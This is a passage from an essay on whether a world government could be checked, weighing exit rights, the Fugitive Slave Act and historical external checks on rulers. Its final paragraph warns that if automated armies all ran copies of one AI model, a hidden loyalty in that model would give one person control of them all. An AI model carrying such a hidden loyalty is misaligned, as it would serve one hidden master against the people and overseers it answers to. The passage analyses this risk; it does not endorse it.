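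| Exit | Freedom to move between regions | Order every region to send people back |

A world government might make exit easier for many people. Rich countries keep most would-be migrants out today, and Somin accepts that a world state could remove those barriers. He doubts that it would, since many governments restrict movement within their own borders.

The United States before its civil war shows how fragile internal exit can be. People who escaped slavery in the South could find refuge in the North, until the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required the authorities there to help return them. Thousands then went on to Canada, where American law did not apply. Under a world government, there would be no country outside its jurisdiction to flee to.

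The same country also shows that a central authority can free people from a local tyranny. The federal army defeated the Southern states and ended slavery there, which the slaves had little prospect of doing alone. A decent world government could be a similar external check on any local ruler who behaved like Idi Amin, without waiting for him to invade a neighbour, though there would be no external check on the world government itself.

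There is little historical evidence of internal checks that worked entirely without foreigners. England's Parliament gained lasting control over the crown only after a Dutch prince landed with an army in 1688. French ships and soldiers helped the American colonies win their independence. The Chinese rebels who drove out the Mongols had hardly any outside help, but they replaced one emperor with another.

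Internal checks would have the best chance if several groups kept real power, including armed forces that the centre could not switch off. These groups would also have to be willing to risk civil war by using that power against a government that broke the rules. Separate commanders would not be enough if the forces were automated. If every region's army ran on copies of the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model would give one person control of them all.
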